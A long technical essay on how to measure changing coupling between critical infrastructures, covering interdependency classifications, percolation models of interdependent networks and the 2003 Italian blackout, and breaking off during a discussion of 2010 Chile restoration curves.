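# Measuring how coupling between critical infrastructures changes over time

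## What coupling means and how infrastructure dependencies are classified

Critical infrastructures are the systems that supply a society with electricity, water, fuel, transport, communications and payments. Each needs some of the others to run. A water utility needs electricity for its pumps, a power plant needs fuel that arrives by rail or pipeline, and both need data links. Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one such system alters the state of another. It varies over time, because a hot afternoon, a half-finished repair, a software update or the retraining of an automated controller can tighten or loosen it without anyone laying a new cable or pipe. Infrastructure research has mostly ignored this variation. *Sources of uncertainty in interdependent infrastructure and their implications* (Reilly, Baroud and colleagues, 2021) examines how the field handles uncertainty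 and finds that most articles assume dependencies to be "fixed and binary", meaning that a link either exists or does not, and that this does not change.

The usual account of coupling in accident theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. His book *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) names complexity and tight coupling as the two conditions that make a major accident more probable over time. Tightly coupled processes are time-dependent, so once one has started, operators cannot pause it while they think. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow adds that steps must follow one sequence, only one method reaches the goal, there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and substitutes exist only where designers included them beforehand. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed part from the rest. A university is loosely coupled,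 since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow placed each kind of system on a chart with coupling on one axis and the complexity of interactions on the other.

A system's place in Perrow's scheme may change over time. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, observe that the scheme implies that a system's vulnerability to small breakdowns is fixed. They contrast this with the view of the organisation theorist Karl Weick, who holds that susceptibility to such disasters can change "within a relatively short time" once people and their limits are considered. Perrow partly agrees, writing that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow flight lanes became feasible. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, go further and attribute the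 safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling, with airspace divided into sectors, tightly controlled handovers between them, and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. Weick had in mind a crew under mounting stress on a single afternoon, a faster change than the redesign that loosened coupling in air traffic control. None of these writers quantifies the changes they describe.

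### Dependencies, interdependencies and graphs

A dependency is a one-way relation in which the state of one infrastructure affects the state of another. In an interdependency, each infrastructure affects the other, directly or through other infrastructures. For example, a city's water pumps depend on the electricity grid. If the city's water utility also supplies cooling water to a power plant on that grid, the two systems are interdependent. Reilly and colleagues call the system that provides a service the parent and the system that needs it the child, which is useful when describing only one direction.

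Engineers draw these relations as a dependency graph, in which nodes represent assets or services and arrows show which ones need which. Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* groups a facility's dependencies into three types: upstream dependencies on what others supply, internal dependencies among the facility's own parts, and downstream dependencies of others on what it provides. An analyst can start at a failed node and trace everything that might fail as a result. A closed loop of arrows shows an interdependency that individual operators may not have noticed. Mapping the dependencies in real networks accurately takes a great deal of work.

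In its simplest form, the graph is a table of ones and zeros, with a one in row *i* and column *j* if node *i* needs node *j*. This is the binary dependency that Reilly and colleagues criticize. The table can show that a hospital needs a substation, but it stays the same if the time the hospital could manage without the substation falls from a week to less than a minute.

### The four types

Most later work builds on the classification in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which distinguishes four types of interdependency. The article cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as evidence that trouble in one infrastructure spreads to others. Penn State World Campus reprints the passages that define the four types.

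Two infrastructures are *physically* interdependent if the state of each depends on the material output of the other. The article's example is a railway and a coal-fired power plant, each of which supplies something the other needs. An infrastructure has a *cyber* interdependency if its state depends on information that an information infrastructure transmits, as when computerised control systems run a power grid or manage the flow of railcars. Infrastructures have a *geographic* interdependency if they are close enough together that one local event can change the state of several at once, as with a bridge and the power line and fibre-optic cable hung beneath it. *Logical* interdependency covers any other mechanism and often results from human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads fill up.

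These definitions use "interdependency" more loosely than the two-way sense above. The cyber definition requires influence in only one direction, from the information system to the infrastructure that uses it. The geographic definition is looser still, since Rinaldi and colleagues state that traffic on the bridge does not influence the current in the line or the messages in the cable. The bridge, line and cable are linked by a possible common cause, meaning a shared component, event or design that makes several systems fail together without one causing another to fail.

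But proximity can also allow a failure in one system to cause a failure in another. Reilly and colleagues compare two cases. A windstorm that blocks roads with debris is likely to bring down power lines in the same streets, and the wind causes both failures. A burst water main can flood internet cables in the same trench, so the water failure causes the communications failure. Both cases count as geographic, but measures of coupling need to separate them because they have different remedies. Burying the power line would prevent the joint failure in the storm, while the cables need protection from the pipe beside them.

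### Six dimensions, and the two that move

The type of interdependency is one of six dimensions in the 2001 framework. Petit and Lewis's *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* lists the other five: operating environment, coupling and response behaviour, type of failure, infrastructure characteristics, and state of operations. The operating environment includes markets, law, security and health requirements, and politics. Infrastructure characteristics include a network's spatial reach and the organisation that runs it. Scalingi and Folga (2013) name cascading, escalating and common cause failures as types of failure. In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes another to fail. In an escalating failure, trouble in one system makes an independent failure elsewhere worse or slower to repair.

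The two dimensions that can change within a day are coupling and response behaviour, and state of operations. Regulation and network layout can also change, but usually over years.

Coupling and response behaviour applies Perrow's distinction to the link between two systems rather than the inside of one. It concerns how tight the link is and whether the receiving infrastructure can adapt when its supply fails. Delay is a large part of this, and delays vary widely. A pump without backup stops as soon as its power fails. At the other extreme, Reilly and colleagues, citing the 2001 article, describe how the California energy crisis contributed over years to losses in agriculture and eventually to problems in banking and finance.

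State of operations is the condition an infrastructure is in when a disturbance arrives, whether normal, under stress or under repair. Some links exist in only one of these conditions. Reilly and colleagues describe a water system that normally needs no natural gas but uses a lot of it during a power cut, when gas drives the key pumps. Heavy rain can disrupt surface travel and add load to the metro as people switch from buses and bicycles. During restoration, the need changes again. A water utility repairing pumps after a hurricane wants to know when each station will get its power back so that it can schedule its crews sensibly, but utilities told one of the researchers that they seldom find out.

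The framework therefore includes categories for recording change over time, but it provides no procedure for measuring them.

### The trouble with "logical"

The logical type has drawn the most criticism. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, call it a residual, catch-all concept that means different things to different people. They imagine city planners asking subway staff about the subway's logical interdependencies. The business side would talk about passengers switching to buses, the operators about how train and bus schedules affect each other, and the station staff about fare evasion. All three answers fit the definition, but there is no obvious way to combine them. Petit and Lewis had complained earlier that the type had become a "catch-all" for human factors and that analysts rarely included it in their assessments.

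Yu and colleagues also argue that defining the logical class by excluding the other three can lead analysts to think that a logical link cannot exist alongside a physical one. This seems the weaker of their two arguments, since Rinaldi and colleagues state that the classes are not mutually exclusive. The criticism that nobody had a structured way to quantify a logical link is harder to answer.

They therefore narrow logical interdependency to human decisions and the formal and informal rules that guide them, state that it can occur together with the other types, and then count rules. An analyst collects the operating rules for a set of facilities and splits each one into who must, may or must not do what, to which object, and under what conditions. The analyst then draws a network that joins each rule to the actors and facilities it mentions, and looks for small recurring patterns, or motifs.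 In motif A, under one rule, one actor does the same thing to two facilities, such as shutting down both whenever either needs repair. In motif B, under a pair of linked rules, one actor treats two facilities differently according to circumstances, such as sending clean water to a stream and dirty water to a tank. Motif C joins facilities with separate operators through a further rule that requires the operators to coordinate. The more motifs a pair of facilities shares, the stronger their logical interdependency.

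Yu and colleagues tried this on a South Korean government guide to storage systems that catch chemical spills and floodwater. They extracted 82 rule statements from one chapter and analyzed ten of them as a demonstration. The two storage tanks within a system shared seven motifs, and six other pairs of facilities shared two each.

This improves on a label because the result has a unit, and an analyst could repeat the count on the next dated edition of a rulebook to see whether it had changed. A change would be harder to interpret. A drafter can change the score by splitting one long rule into two, even if operators do nothing differently. Yu and colleagues concede that the frequencies depend on which documents the analyst includes and how they are written, and that staff may ignore written rules or follow unwritten ones. A high count may even be a good sign if the rules in question provide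 for backup. An analyst also cannot convert seven motifs into hours of delay or a share of service lost.

### What a type leaves unmeasured

The physical type, which looks the most solid of the four, has the same gap. Reilly and colleagues use the example of a water pumping station that runs on grid electricity. Even when everyone knows the link exists, the flow between the two systems is uncertain because it depends on how much power the grid can provide, how much the station requires, and the condition of the cable between them. If the station has a diesel generator, that could also run short of fuel. Reilly and colleagues mention that generators at mobile phone towers have sometimes been low on fuel when an outage began, or have run dry during it. With invented figures, a generator that burns 20 litres an hour would empty a full 960-litre tank in 48 hours. The same calculation applies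 to other tank sizes and burn rates.

| Situation when the grid fails | Fuel in tank | Fuel use per hour | Time until pumping stops | Type of dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tank, ordinary demand | 960 litres | 20 litres | 48 hours | Physical |
| After a 36-hour outage, before a refill | 240 litres | 20 litres | 12 hours | Physical |
| Same tank, pumps working harder | 240 litres | 30 litres | 8 hours | Physical |
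| Empty tank | 0 litres | none | 0 hours | Physical |

The delay is the amount of fuel in the tank divided by the rate at which the generator burns it. Both can change from one day to the next, so the delay can fall from two days to zero while the label in the last column stays the same. The label would also stay the same if a program that schedules the pumps were retrained, even if the new version ran them at hours when the tank tends to be low.

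This example involves two easily confused kinds of time. One is the number of hours since the grid failed, which the table gives, and the other is the calendar date of the failure, which determines which row of the table applies. Even an accurate figure for the station's delay describes only one date, so showing that coupling has changed takes at least two figures from different dates.

The label also omits the strength of the dependency. If the generator can drive only half the pumps, the station loses half its capacity at once and the rest when the fuel runs out. *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) bases its model on the point that both partial and full loss of function can cascade from one infrastructure to the next. New links can also appear while the generator is running, because the station then depends on diesel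 deliveries, which require open roads and a fuel depot that may itself need the grid. A graph of normal operations would probably omit this dependency on diesel.

Reilly and colleagues describe the delay by defining a probability, P(*T* ≤ *t* | *A*), where *A* is the initial event and *T* is the time before its effects reach the dependent system. This is the probability that the effects have begun by time *t*, given that *A* has happened. For a utility with a hundred pumping stations, each with a different fuel level, it gives the share of stations that will have stopped by each hour of a blackout. Reilly and colleagues do not estimate this probability for any real system.

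### What a measure of changing coupling has to state

A usable measure of coupling needs a quantity with a unit, such as the hours between losing grid supply and losing pumping, the percentage of pumping capacity lost for each percentage point of grid supply lost, or the number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Coupling can weaken by one of these measures while it strengthens by another. For example, a bigger generator with the same fuel tank might keep more pumps running, but for a shorter time. An index from 0 to 1 that blends the measures would hide this difference.

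A measure of coupling also needs an estimation window, the period over which the analyst pools data to get one value. Pooling is necessary because a single outage provides little information, but it can produce a value that was not true at any point in the window. If the pumping station had 48 hours of fuel for the first half of a year and 12 hours for the second, with equal numbers of outages in each, the annual average is 30 hours, a delay the station did not have on any day. Shorter windows avoid this problem but contain fewer events. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of events, so halving the window, and with it the number of outages, makes the error about 40 per cent larger. The analyst therefore has to report the value with its uncertainty. If the plausible ranges for two years overlap heavily, the difference between them may be due to chance, and it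 would be premature to report that coupling has tightened.

The hardest requirement is to explain how common causes were distinguished from influence. Suppose high winds blow on 1 per cent of days. On a windy day, a road has a 50 per cent chance of closing and a nearby power line has a 50 per cent chance of failing, independently of each other. On a calm day, each chance is 0.1 per cent. The road is closed on about 0.6 per cent of days overall, but on about 42 per cent of days when the line is down. An analyst with only the outage logs would conclude that the line strongly affects the road, although in this example it has no effect on the road.

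Weather records would resolve this case. On windy days, the road closes half the time whether or not the line has failed, so the apparent link disappears once the analyst compares only those days. But the analyst has to know to check for wind. The order of events helps only a little, because failures hours apart can come from either a dependency or direct damage. A storm can cut the grid at noon and stop a pump at midnight, when its fuel runs out, or it can damage both systems directly at different hours. A deliberate test gives the clearest evidence, such as when a utility disconnects one pumping station from the grid on a calm day and times what happens. No operator would black out a region for such a test, so measurements at that scale have to rely mostly on records of real failures. A storm, a shared software fault or a problem at a common supplier may have caused both failures without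 appearing in either log.

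## The 2003 Italian blackout and percolation models of dependent networks

The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 became the standard example of a power grid and a communication network bringing each other down. Swissinfo reported some 55 million people without power, some for up to 18 hours. The blackout began in Switzerland at 03:01, when a transmission line over the Lukmanier pass flashed over to trees and tripped. According to Hong Kong's Environment and Ecology Bureau, the line was carrying only 86 per cent of its capacity at the time. Its current shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, and at 03:11 the Swiss grid coordinator phoned its Italian counterpart to ask for help. The *Annual Report 2003* of UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, records that Italy had cut its imports by about 300 megawatts by 03:21, which was not enough. At 03:25 a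 second Swiss line, probably sagging from the heat of its overload, also flashed over to a tree. The remaining lines into Italy then tripped automatically, almost together, and left the country isolated.

No communication network fails in this sequence. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems (2004), the two primary causes in UCTE's final report were the failed attempt to switch the Lukmanier line back on and the slow reaction of the Swiss operators. Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, write that the blackout degraded several communication networks, whose partial failure then hampered the remote control system that operators needed to restore the grid. This interdependency slowed the recovery but did not start the collapse.

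Later accounts by physicists differ from UCTE's. *Networking* (2011), a review, states that the interdependence of the power network and the Internet "was the cause" of the blackout. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes a small grid failure that cascaded between the two networks until it became extensive in both. UCTE's sequence of trees, overloads and phone calls supports neither account. The mathematical theory developed around the blackout could still be correct about other systems, but the blackout is poor evidence for it.

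### Observed networks, assumed links

Rosato and colleagues modelled how faults in the Italian grid would affect a data network. The grid was the 380-kilovolt transmission system, with 310 nodes and 361 lines. The data network was the 39-node, 58-link backbone of GARR, which connects Italian universities and research institutes. They inferred both layouts from public documents. They had no documents for the links between the two networks, so they assumed that each GARR node drew its power from the nearest grid node that delivers electricity to users. They also assumed that a GARR node switches off when its grid node receives less than a fraction α of its normal power. They set α at 0.75 because no realistic figure was available.

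In each simulation they removed one, two or three power lines at random and recalculated the flows with simplified equations. They then cut demand by as little as possible until no line was overloaded, switched off the GARR nodes that fell below the threshold, and sent simulated data packets through the remaining network. Losses of under 1 per cent in the grid's service accompanied much larger losses in GARR's. Part of this amplification arises because the researchers assigned GARR an arbitrary, very long delivery time whenever the faults split it into pieces, and even a slight loss of power could split so small a network. Their rule for switching off nodes also leaves out backup generators, which they mention can run routers for hours. The model represents only GARR's dependency on the grid, so it cannot produce a mutual cascade.

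Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010, added dependence in the other direction, so that power stations also need communication nodes for control. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, reprint that paper's map of Italy, which shows stations and servers at their real coordinates, with each server depending on the nearest station. In this example, one station fails and four servers lose power. Three more servers then lose contact with the main part of the communication network and stop working. The stations tied to those servers shut down and cut off further stations, until more than half of the system is out.

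The caption fairly calls this a "cartoon of a typical cascade". The node positions are real, but every link between the two networks is inferred from proximity, and the cascade also requires assuming that no server has a battery and that no station can run without its server.

### How a cascade proceeds

Percolation theory describes how a network falls apart as nodes disappear at random. When the share of nodes that survives an attack, *p*, is high, most survivors belong to a single connected cluster, the giant component, which spans a sizeable part of the network. Below a critical value, *p*c, only small fragments remain. Buldyrev and colleagues count a node as working only if it belongs to the giant component. This criterion is harsh for a power grid, because a fragment with both a generator and some customers may be able to keep running.

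In the basic model, every node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and if either node fails, so does the other. The cascade then runs as follows.

1. An attack removes a share 1 − *p* of the nodes in A, and their partners in B stop working.
2. The losses strand other nodes in A outside its giant component. These stop too, along with their partners in B.
3. B has different internal links from A, so its losses strand a different set of nodes. Their partners in A stop.
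4. The damage passes back and forth until a round strands nobody, or until nothing is left.

The surviving nodes form the mutual giant component, which the review *Multilayer network science* (Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) defines as the largest group of nodes that can all reach one another within every layer.

### The equations for random networks

The calculation is simplest for random networks in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. The number of links per node then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *k*, called the mean degree. If a node has on average *m* links to a group of nodes, the chance that it has none is e^(−*m*).

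For a single network, let *P* be the share of all original nodes that end up in the giant component. A node belongs to it if the node survived the attack, which has probability *p*, and has at least one link to another member. On average a node has *kP* such links, so

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

*P* = 0 is always a solution. Any other solution must satisfy *kp* = *y*/(1 − e^(−*y*)), where *y* = *kP*. The right-hand side is close to 1 when *y* is tiny and increases with *y*, so a second solution exists only if *kp* is greater than 1. The threshold is therefore *p*c = 1/*k*. With a mean degree of 4, a single network collapses when 25 per cent of its nodes remain. Since *y* is close to zero at that point, the giant component has already shrunk to almost nothing, and the collapse is gradual.

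In a fully dependent pair, a node needs a link to the mutual component in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other network. The two networks have independent wiring, so the probabilities multiply:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The same substitution gives *kp* = *y*/(1 − e^(−*y*))². This time the right-hand side is large for both very small and large *y*, with a minimum in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives e^*y* = 1 + 2*y*, which holds at *y* ≈ 1.2564, where the right-hand side equals 2.4554. If *kp* is below this minimum, the only solution is *P* = 0. Buldyrev and colleagues get the same two numbers through a longer derivation.

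With a mean degree of 4, the threshold is 2.4554/4, or about 61 per cent of nodes remaining. At that point the mutual component still contains 1.2564/4, or about 31 per cent, of the original nodes. Removing slightly more nodes makes it vanish. The pair therefore fails after losing 39 per cent of the nodes in one network, whereas a single network can lose 75 per cent before failing.

The table covers two very large random networks with a mean degree of 4. It shows the share of each network's original nodes that still work at each stage, calculated with the recursion that Buldyrev and colleagues give.

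| Stage | Network that fragments | 70% of A's nodes survive the attack | 55% of A's nodes survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 65% | 46% |
| 2 | B | 59% | 35% |
| 3 | A | 57% | 28% |
| 4 | B | 56% | 21% |
| 5 | A | 56% | 11% |
| 6 | B | 56% | 0% |

In a single network, the failures would stop at stage 1. After the heavier attack, that network would keep 46 per cent of its nodes, while the two coupled networks would lose all of theirs.

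A single network with a few very well-connected hubs survives random failures better than one whose nodes have similar numbers of links. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that the reverse is true when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

Published thresholds for equally fragile networks differ depending on whether the attack hits one network or both. The figure of 61 per cent applies when nodes are removed from A only, as in Buldyrev and colleagues. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, use a larger attack that removes the same share of nodes from both networks. If a share *p* of the nodes in each network is left, a dependent pair survives the attack with probability *p*², because the attack must miss both nodes. The networks collapse when *p*²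 falls to 0.614, which means that about 78 per cent of the nodes in each network remain.

### The dependent fraction

Real networks contain nodes that can manage alone, such as servers with emergency power. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, allow for them with a dependent fraction, *q*, the share of nodes in one network that fail if their partner in the other network fails. It can differ by direction, so *q*A is the share of A's nodes that need B, and *q*B the share of B's nodes that need A. If *g*(*x*) is the proportion of remaining nodes in the giant component when a share *x* remains, the end state satisfies

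*x* = *p*[1 − *q*A(1 − *g*B(*y*))] and *y* = 1 − *q*B(1 − *p* *g*A(*x*)).

Here *x* and *y* are the shares of nodes remaining in A and B before the stranded nodes drop out. A node in A remains if the attack missed it and it has not lost a partner that it needs. The attack does not touch B, so a node in B can disappear only by losing a partner that it needs. When the fraction of dependent nodes is 1 in both networks, these equations describe the fully dependent pair.

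As the dependent fractions fall, the collapse changes from abrupt to gradual. For random networks with a mean degree of 2.5, Parshani and colleagues show an abrupt collapse when *q*A is 0.7 and *q*B is 0.6, and a gradual one when *q*A is 0.2 and *q*B is 0.75. In the gradual case, damage still passes back and forth between the networks, but they shrink smoothly towards nothing instead of collapsing suddenly from a working state.

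The critical value at which the switch happens depends on the arrangement. If every node in B needs A, only A is attacked, and the two mean degrees are equal, the switch comes at a *q*A of about 0.21. For two similar random networks that are both attacked, Bashan and colleagues derive *q*c = 1 − (√(2*k* + 1) − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the mean degree. This gives 0.5 for a mean degree of 4. *q* would therefore be worth tracking over the years. If utilities installed enough batteries to lower it from 0.6 to 0.4, the theory predicts that failures would become more gradual as well as less frequent.

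That prediction fails for networks laid out on a map. Power lines have a typical length, and few cross a whole country. Bashan and colleagues therefore model such networks as square lattices, in which each node connects only to its immediate neighbours, and assign dependency partners in the other lattice at random. Any *q* above zero then produces an abrupt collapse. At a *q* of 0.5, the random networks with a mean degree of 4 shrink to nothing by the time they reach the threshold, while the lattices collapse with about half of their nodes still working.

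Whether a collapse is abrupt depends on how steeply the giant component shrinks near its threshold. It is abrupt when the loss of one node in a network removes enough nodes from the other to cause at least one further loss in the first. In the symmetric model this condition is *p*²*q* *g*′(*x*) = 1, where *g*′ is the slope of the giant component's share. The slope at the threshold is finite for a random network, so a small *q* cannot satisfy the condition, but it is infinite for a lattice, so any *q* can.

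*Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes how the collapse of two coupled lattices depends on the distance between partner nodes. If each node depends on the node at the same position in the other lattice, the pair behaves exactly like a single lattice, with a threshold of 59.3 per cent. If partners are within a few lattice steps of each other, the threshold is higher but the collapse is still gradual. The collapse becomes abrupt only beyond a critical distance. The map of Italy, the best-known illustration of the theory, assigned each server to its nearest station, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind the alarming result for lattices.

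The critical value also depends on the process running on the network. Bonamassa, Gross and Havlin (2021), in *Interdependent couplings map to thermal, higher-order interactions*, replace percolation with a model of interacting magnetic spins. In that model, even random networks collapse abruptly at any *q* above zero. A network with a measured *q* of 0.3 could therefore be safe or in danger, depending on whether it carries electricity, data or something else and on how the partners are placed.

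### Cascade duration and superconductors

Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, calculate how long a cascade lasts at the threshold. At this point, each failed node causes on average one further failure in its own network in the next round (a branching ratio of 1), so the cascade can continue for many rounds with roughly constant losses. It may die out by chance. If it survives, the accumulated damage thins the networks, the branching ratio slowly rises above 1, and the collapse accelerates.

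The number of rounds grows with the cube root of the number of nodes, *N*. The chance of collapse depends on the cube of the initial number of failures, divided by *N*. In a system with a thousand times as many nodes, a cascade at the threshold would last about ten times as many rounds, and it would take about ten times as many initial failures to create the same risk. Dilmoney and colleagues confirm these relations by simulating pairs of random networks. They use no grid data and measure duration in rounds of the calculation. In a real system, a round could take a fraction of a second if a relay trips, or half a day if a battery has to run down first. The results therefore describe the shape of a cascade over time but not how quickly one infrastructure affects another.

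Gross and colleagues concede that the theory "could not be proved" on real infrastructures, so they used a laboratory substitute. They stacked two networks of disordered superconducting material with a layer between them that blocks electric current but conducts heat, which acts as the dependency links. A superconductor loses its resistance below a critical temperature, which varies from place to place in a disordered material. When a segment becomes resistive, it gives off heat that warms the other network and may make segments there resistive too.

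Measured separately, each network changes gradually between the superconducting and resistive states as the temperature changes. When heat passes between them, both change abruptly at the same temperature. They also show hysteresis: the jump happens at a different temperature during heating than during cooling. The experiment shows that mutual feedback can turn two gradual transitions into one abrupt transition in a physical system, not only in computer simulations.

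It gives no value of *q* for a grid and no evidence that a power station stops when it loses a server. The comparison with percolation also has limits. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation calibrated on the experiments to examine how far the heat spreads. Heat that travels further is weaker at each point, whereas a dependency link in the percolation models is equally strong at any length. In the simulation, long-range coupling can make the superconducting state more stable during heating, while long-range links in the percolation models tend to do harm. Links in the standard percolation models spread only failure, but the heat links can also spread recovery, because a segment that turns superconducting stops warming its neighbours.

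### Power flow and the benefits of a control link

Electrical engineers object that grids do not fail by percolation, in which damage travels only along links to neighbours. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, a 2014 preprint by Korkali, Veneman and colleagues of a paper published in 2017, explains that when a line trips, its current spreads over the parallel paths according to Kirchhoff's and Ohm's laws. The next line to fail is the one this overloads, which may be hundreds of miles away. The Swiss lines failed by overload in 2003. The loss of the Lukmanier line left the line between Sils and Soazza connected but carrying too much current.

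Another objection is that percolation models include the harm that links between networks can do but leave out the benefit. A communication network, for example, allows a control centre to detect an overloaded line and reduce generation or demand before the line trips. Korkali and colleagues tested how much this omission matters on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They linked a share *q* of the nodes to a communication network, removed 5 per cent of the nodes at random and compared four sets of rules.

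| Model | What happens when a communication node fails | Effect of a higher *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled topological (percolation) | Its partner in the grid fails, and so do stranded nodes | Less robust |
| Ideal smart grid | Batteries prevent such failures | More robust |
| Non-ideal smart grid | The control centre may lose sight and control of grid nodes | More robust |
| Vulnerable smart grid | Generators and loads at the partner node stop at once | Less robust |

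In the non-ideal version, a communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that the grid has cut. Even though power cuts could disable communication nodes in this way, the system was most robust with full coupling, whereas in the percolation model zero coupling was optimal.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review by percolation researchers, accepts that coupling helps if a power station keeps running when its control unit fails. If the station fails too, robustness falls as coupling increases, as the topological models predict. Korkali and colleagues found the same in their vulnerable version. The two sides therefore agree on what happens in each case but disagree about which case describes real equipment. Korkali and colleagues call the vulnerable case unrealistic because industry design standards are meant to prevent it. That is a good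 reason to expect it to be rare, but only an inspection can show whether the equipment meets those standards.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) examines networks derived from interdependent power grids, in which a neighbouring network can absorb excess load. Raising the share of interconnections from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70 per cent, but beyond a certain point further connections increased the danger. Korkali and colleagues found no such intermediate optimum in any of their models. The disagreement is understandable, because a line that shares load between grids does a different job from a data link that carries measurements and commands.

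The physics-based models also have weaknesses. Korkali and colleagues had no map of Poland's communication network, so they copied the grid and randomly rewired 10 per cent of the copy's links. They also assumed that the control centre would choose the best available action and send it in time to all the nodes it could reach. In 2003 the Swiss operators reacted too slowly, which suggests both that a better control link might have helped Italy and that modellers should not assume a prompt, correct response.

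On balance, the objection succeeds against *q* as a measure of how dangerous coupling is, because the same increase in *q* made the Polish model safer under two sets of rules and less safe under the other two. Topology still matters, since Korkali and colleagues report that under both kinds of model, lattices were the most fragile networks and scale-free networks, which have a few large hubs, were the most robust. But a value of *q* means little until we know what a station does when its data link fails.

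### Can anyone measure *q* twice?

The models treat *q* as an input. Rosato and colleagues lacked data, so they chose a value for their coupling parameter, and the percolation papers vary *q* from 0 to 1. Tracking *q* over time would require identifying which nodes actually depend on which, then repeating the measurement later.

The best indication of the effort involved comes from Puerto Rico, where researchers from Argonne National Laboratory began mapping the connections among the island's infrastructures after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Spizzirri's *Advanced tools reveal critical infrastructure connections and help mitigate disasters* quotes one of them, Josh Bergerson, as saying that the team established "a couple of hundred" connections out of tens of thousands in six months. Public data covered many individual systems, but nobody collected information on the links between them, such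 as which substation supplies which waterworks, so the researchers had to go and look. If the total were 20,000, a low reading of Bergerson's phrase, a complete map would take about 50 years at that pace, and the early entries would be long out of date by then.

An analyst could estimate the fraction *q* without a complete map by picking sites at random and checking whether each one depends on the other network. With 200 sites and a true *q* of 0.5, the estimate would be within about 7 percentage points of the true value 19 times out of 20. This is accurate enough to tell a *q* of 0.5 from one of 0.7, but detecting smaller changes requires larger samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.50 to 0.45, the analyst would need two separate samples of nearly 1,600 sites each. If a site takes as long to check as a connection did in Puerto Rico, each survey would last about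 four years.

Returning to the same sites would take much less work. If ten of the original 200 had acquired adequate backup and none had lost it, the change would be unlikely to be due to chance. The survey would have to include sites that turn out to have no dependency. A list of confirmed connections, like the one from Puerto Rico, cannot provide *q* because it gives the number of dependent nodes found but not the number examined.

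The surveyor would also have to choose an outage length. A server with eight hours of battery power counts as independent in a two-hour blackout but dependent in a two-day one, so the same network has a higher *q* for longer outages. Percolation models don't account for this, since a dependent node in them fails as soon as its partner does. A practical version of *q* could be, for example, the share of servers that would stop within eight hours of losing grid power. That share would rise as batteries aged and fall when operators replaced them.

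Because fieldwork was slow, Argonne's researchers turned to inferring links instead. They are building what they call a hypergraph, a generic set of all the reasonable ways in which infrastructure assets might connect, and they fill it in with real data for a particular place. This may be good enough for planning repairs, but it is a poor way to detect change, because an inferred link stays the same until someone changes the data or the rule behind it. The nearest-station rule used for Italy has the same defect, since it would give the same links even after every server in the country received a new battery.

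A survey of *q* could also miss a change in how an AI controller behaves. Suppose a grid operator retrains the program that decides which loads to cut when a line is overloaded. The data links, batteries and stations would be unchanged, so even a perfect survey would find the same *q*. But if the new version cut load a minute later than the old one, an overload that used to stop at one line might spread to the next.

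## The 2010 Chile earthquake and the timing of service restoration

Repair records from a disaster show the order in which services came back, whereas a survey of batteries and generators describes dependencies before anything fails. On 27 February 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off the coast of Maule in central Chile and interrupted electricity, telephone and water services. Dueñas-Osorio and Kwasinski (2012), in *Quantification of Lifeline System Interdependencies*, used the restoration curves of these services, which plot how much of each service was working over time after the earthquake. They calculated how closely pairs of curves moved together and treated the result as the strength of coupling between the two services.

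### From recovery curves to coupling strengths

If telephone exchanges need grid power, telephone service should return soon after electricity does. To look for this pattern, an analyst shifts one curve along the other a day at a time and notes how well they match at each shift. The standard tool is the cross-correlation function. For two daily series *u* and *v* with means *ū* and *v̄*, it is

ρ(*h*) = Σ(*u*ₜ − *ū*)(*v*ₜ₊ₕ − *v̄*) / √[Σ(*u*ₜ − *ū*)² × Σ(*v*ₜ − *v̄*)²].

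Here *h* is the lag in days, and a positive *h* means *v* follows *u*. A value near 1 means the series rise and fall together at that lag, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relation. The analyst keeps the highest positive value, called the peak, and its lag.

Dueñas-Osorio and Kwasinski interpret a high peak without a significant lag as operational interdependence, in which one service needs another to function. They interpret a high peak with a significant lag as logistical interdependence, which arises during repairs, for example when water crews need telephones to coordinate their work. Both interpretations hold only if they agree with field information. The researchers also combine the peak and the lag into a single index called synthesized coupling strength.

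Restoration curves all rise, which makes them awkward for this kind of analysis. The invented figures below show how much this matters. Both services start at 20 per cent on the day before the table begins, and each day telephones gain what electricity gained the day before.

| Day | Power restored | Phones restored | Power gain (points) | Phone gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
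| 2 | 60% | 30% | 30 | 10 |
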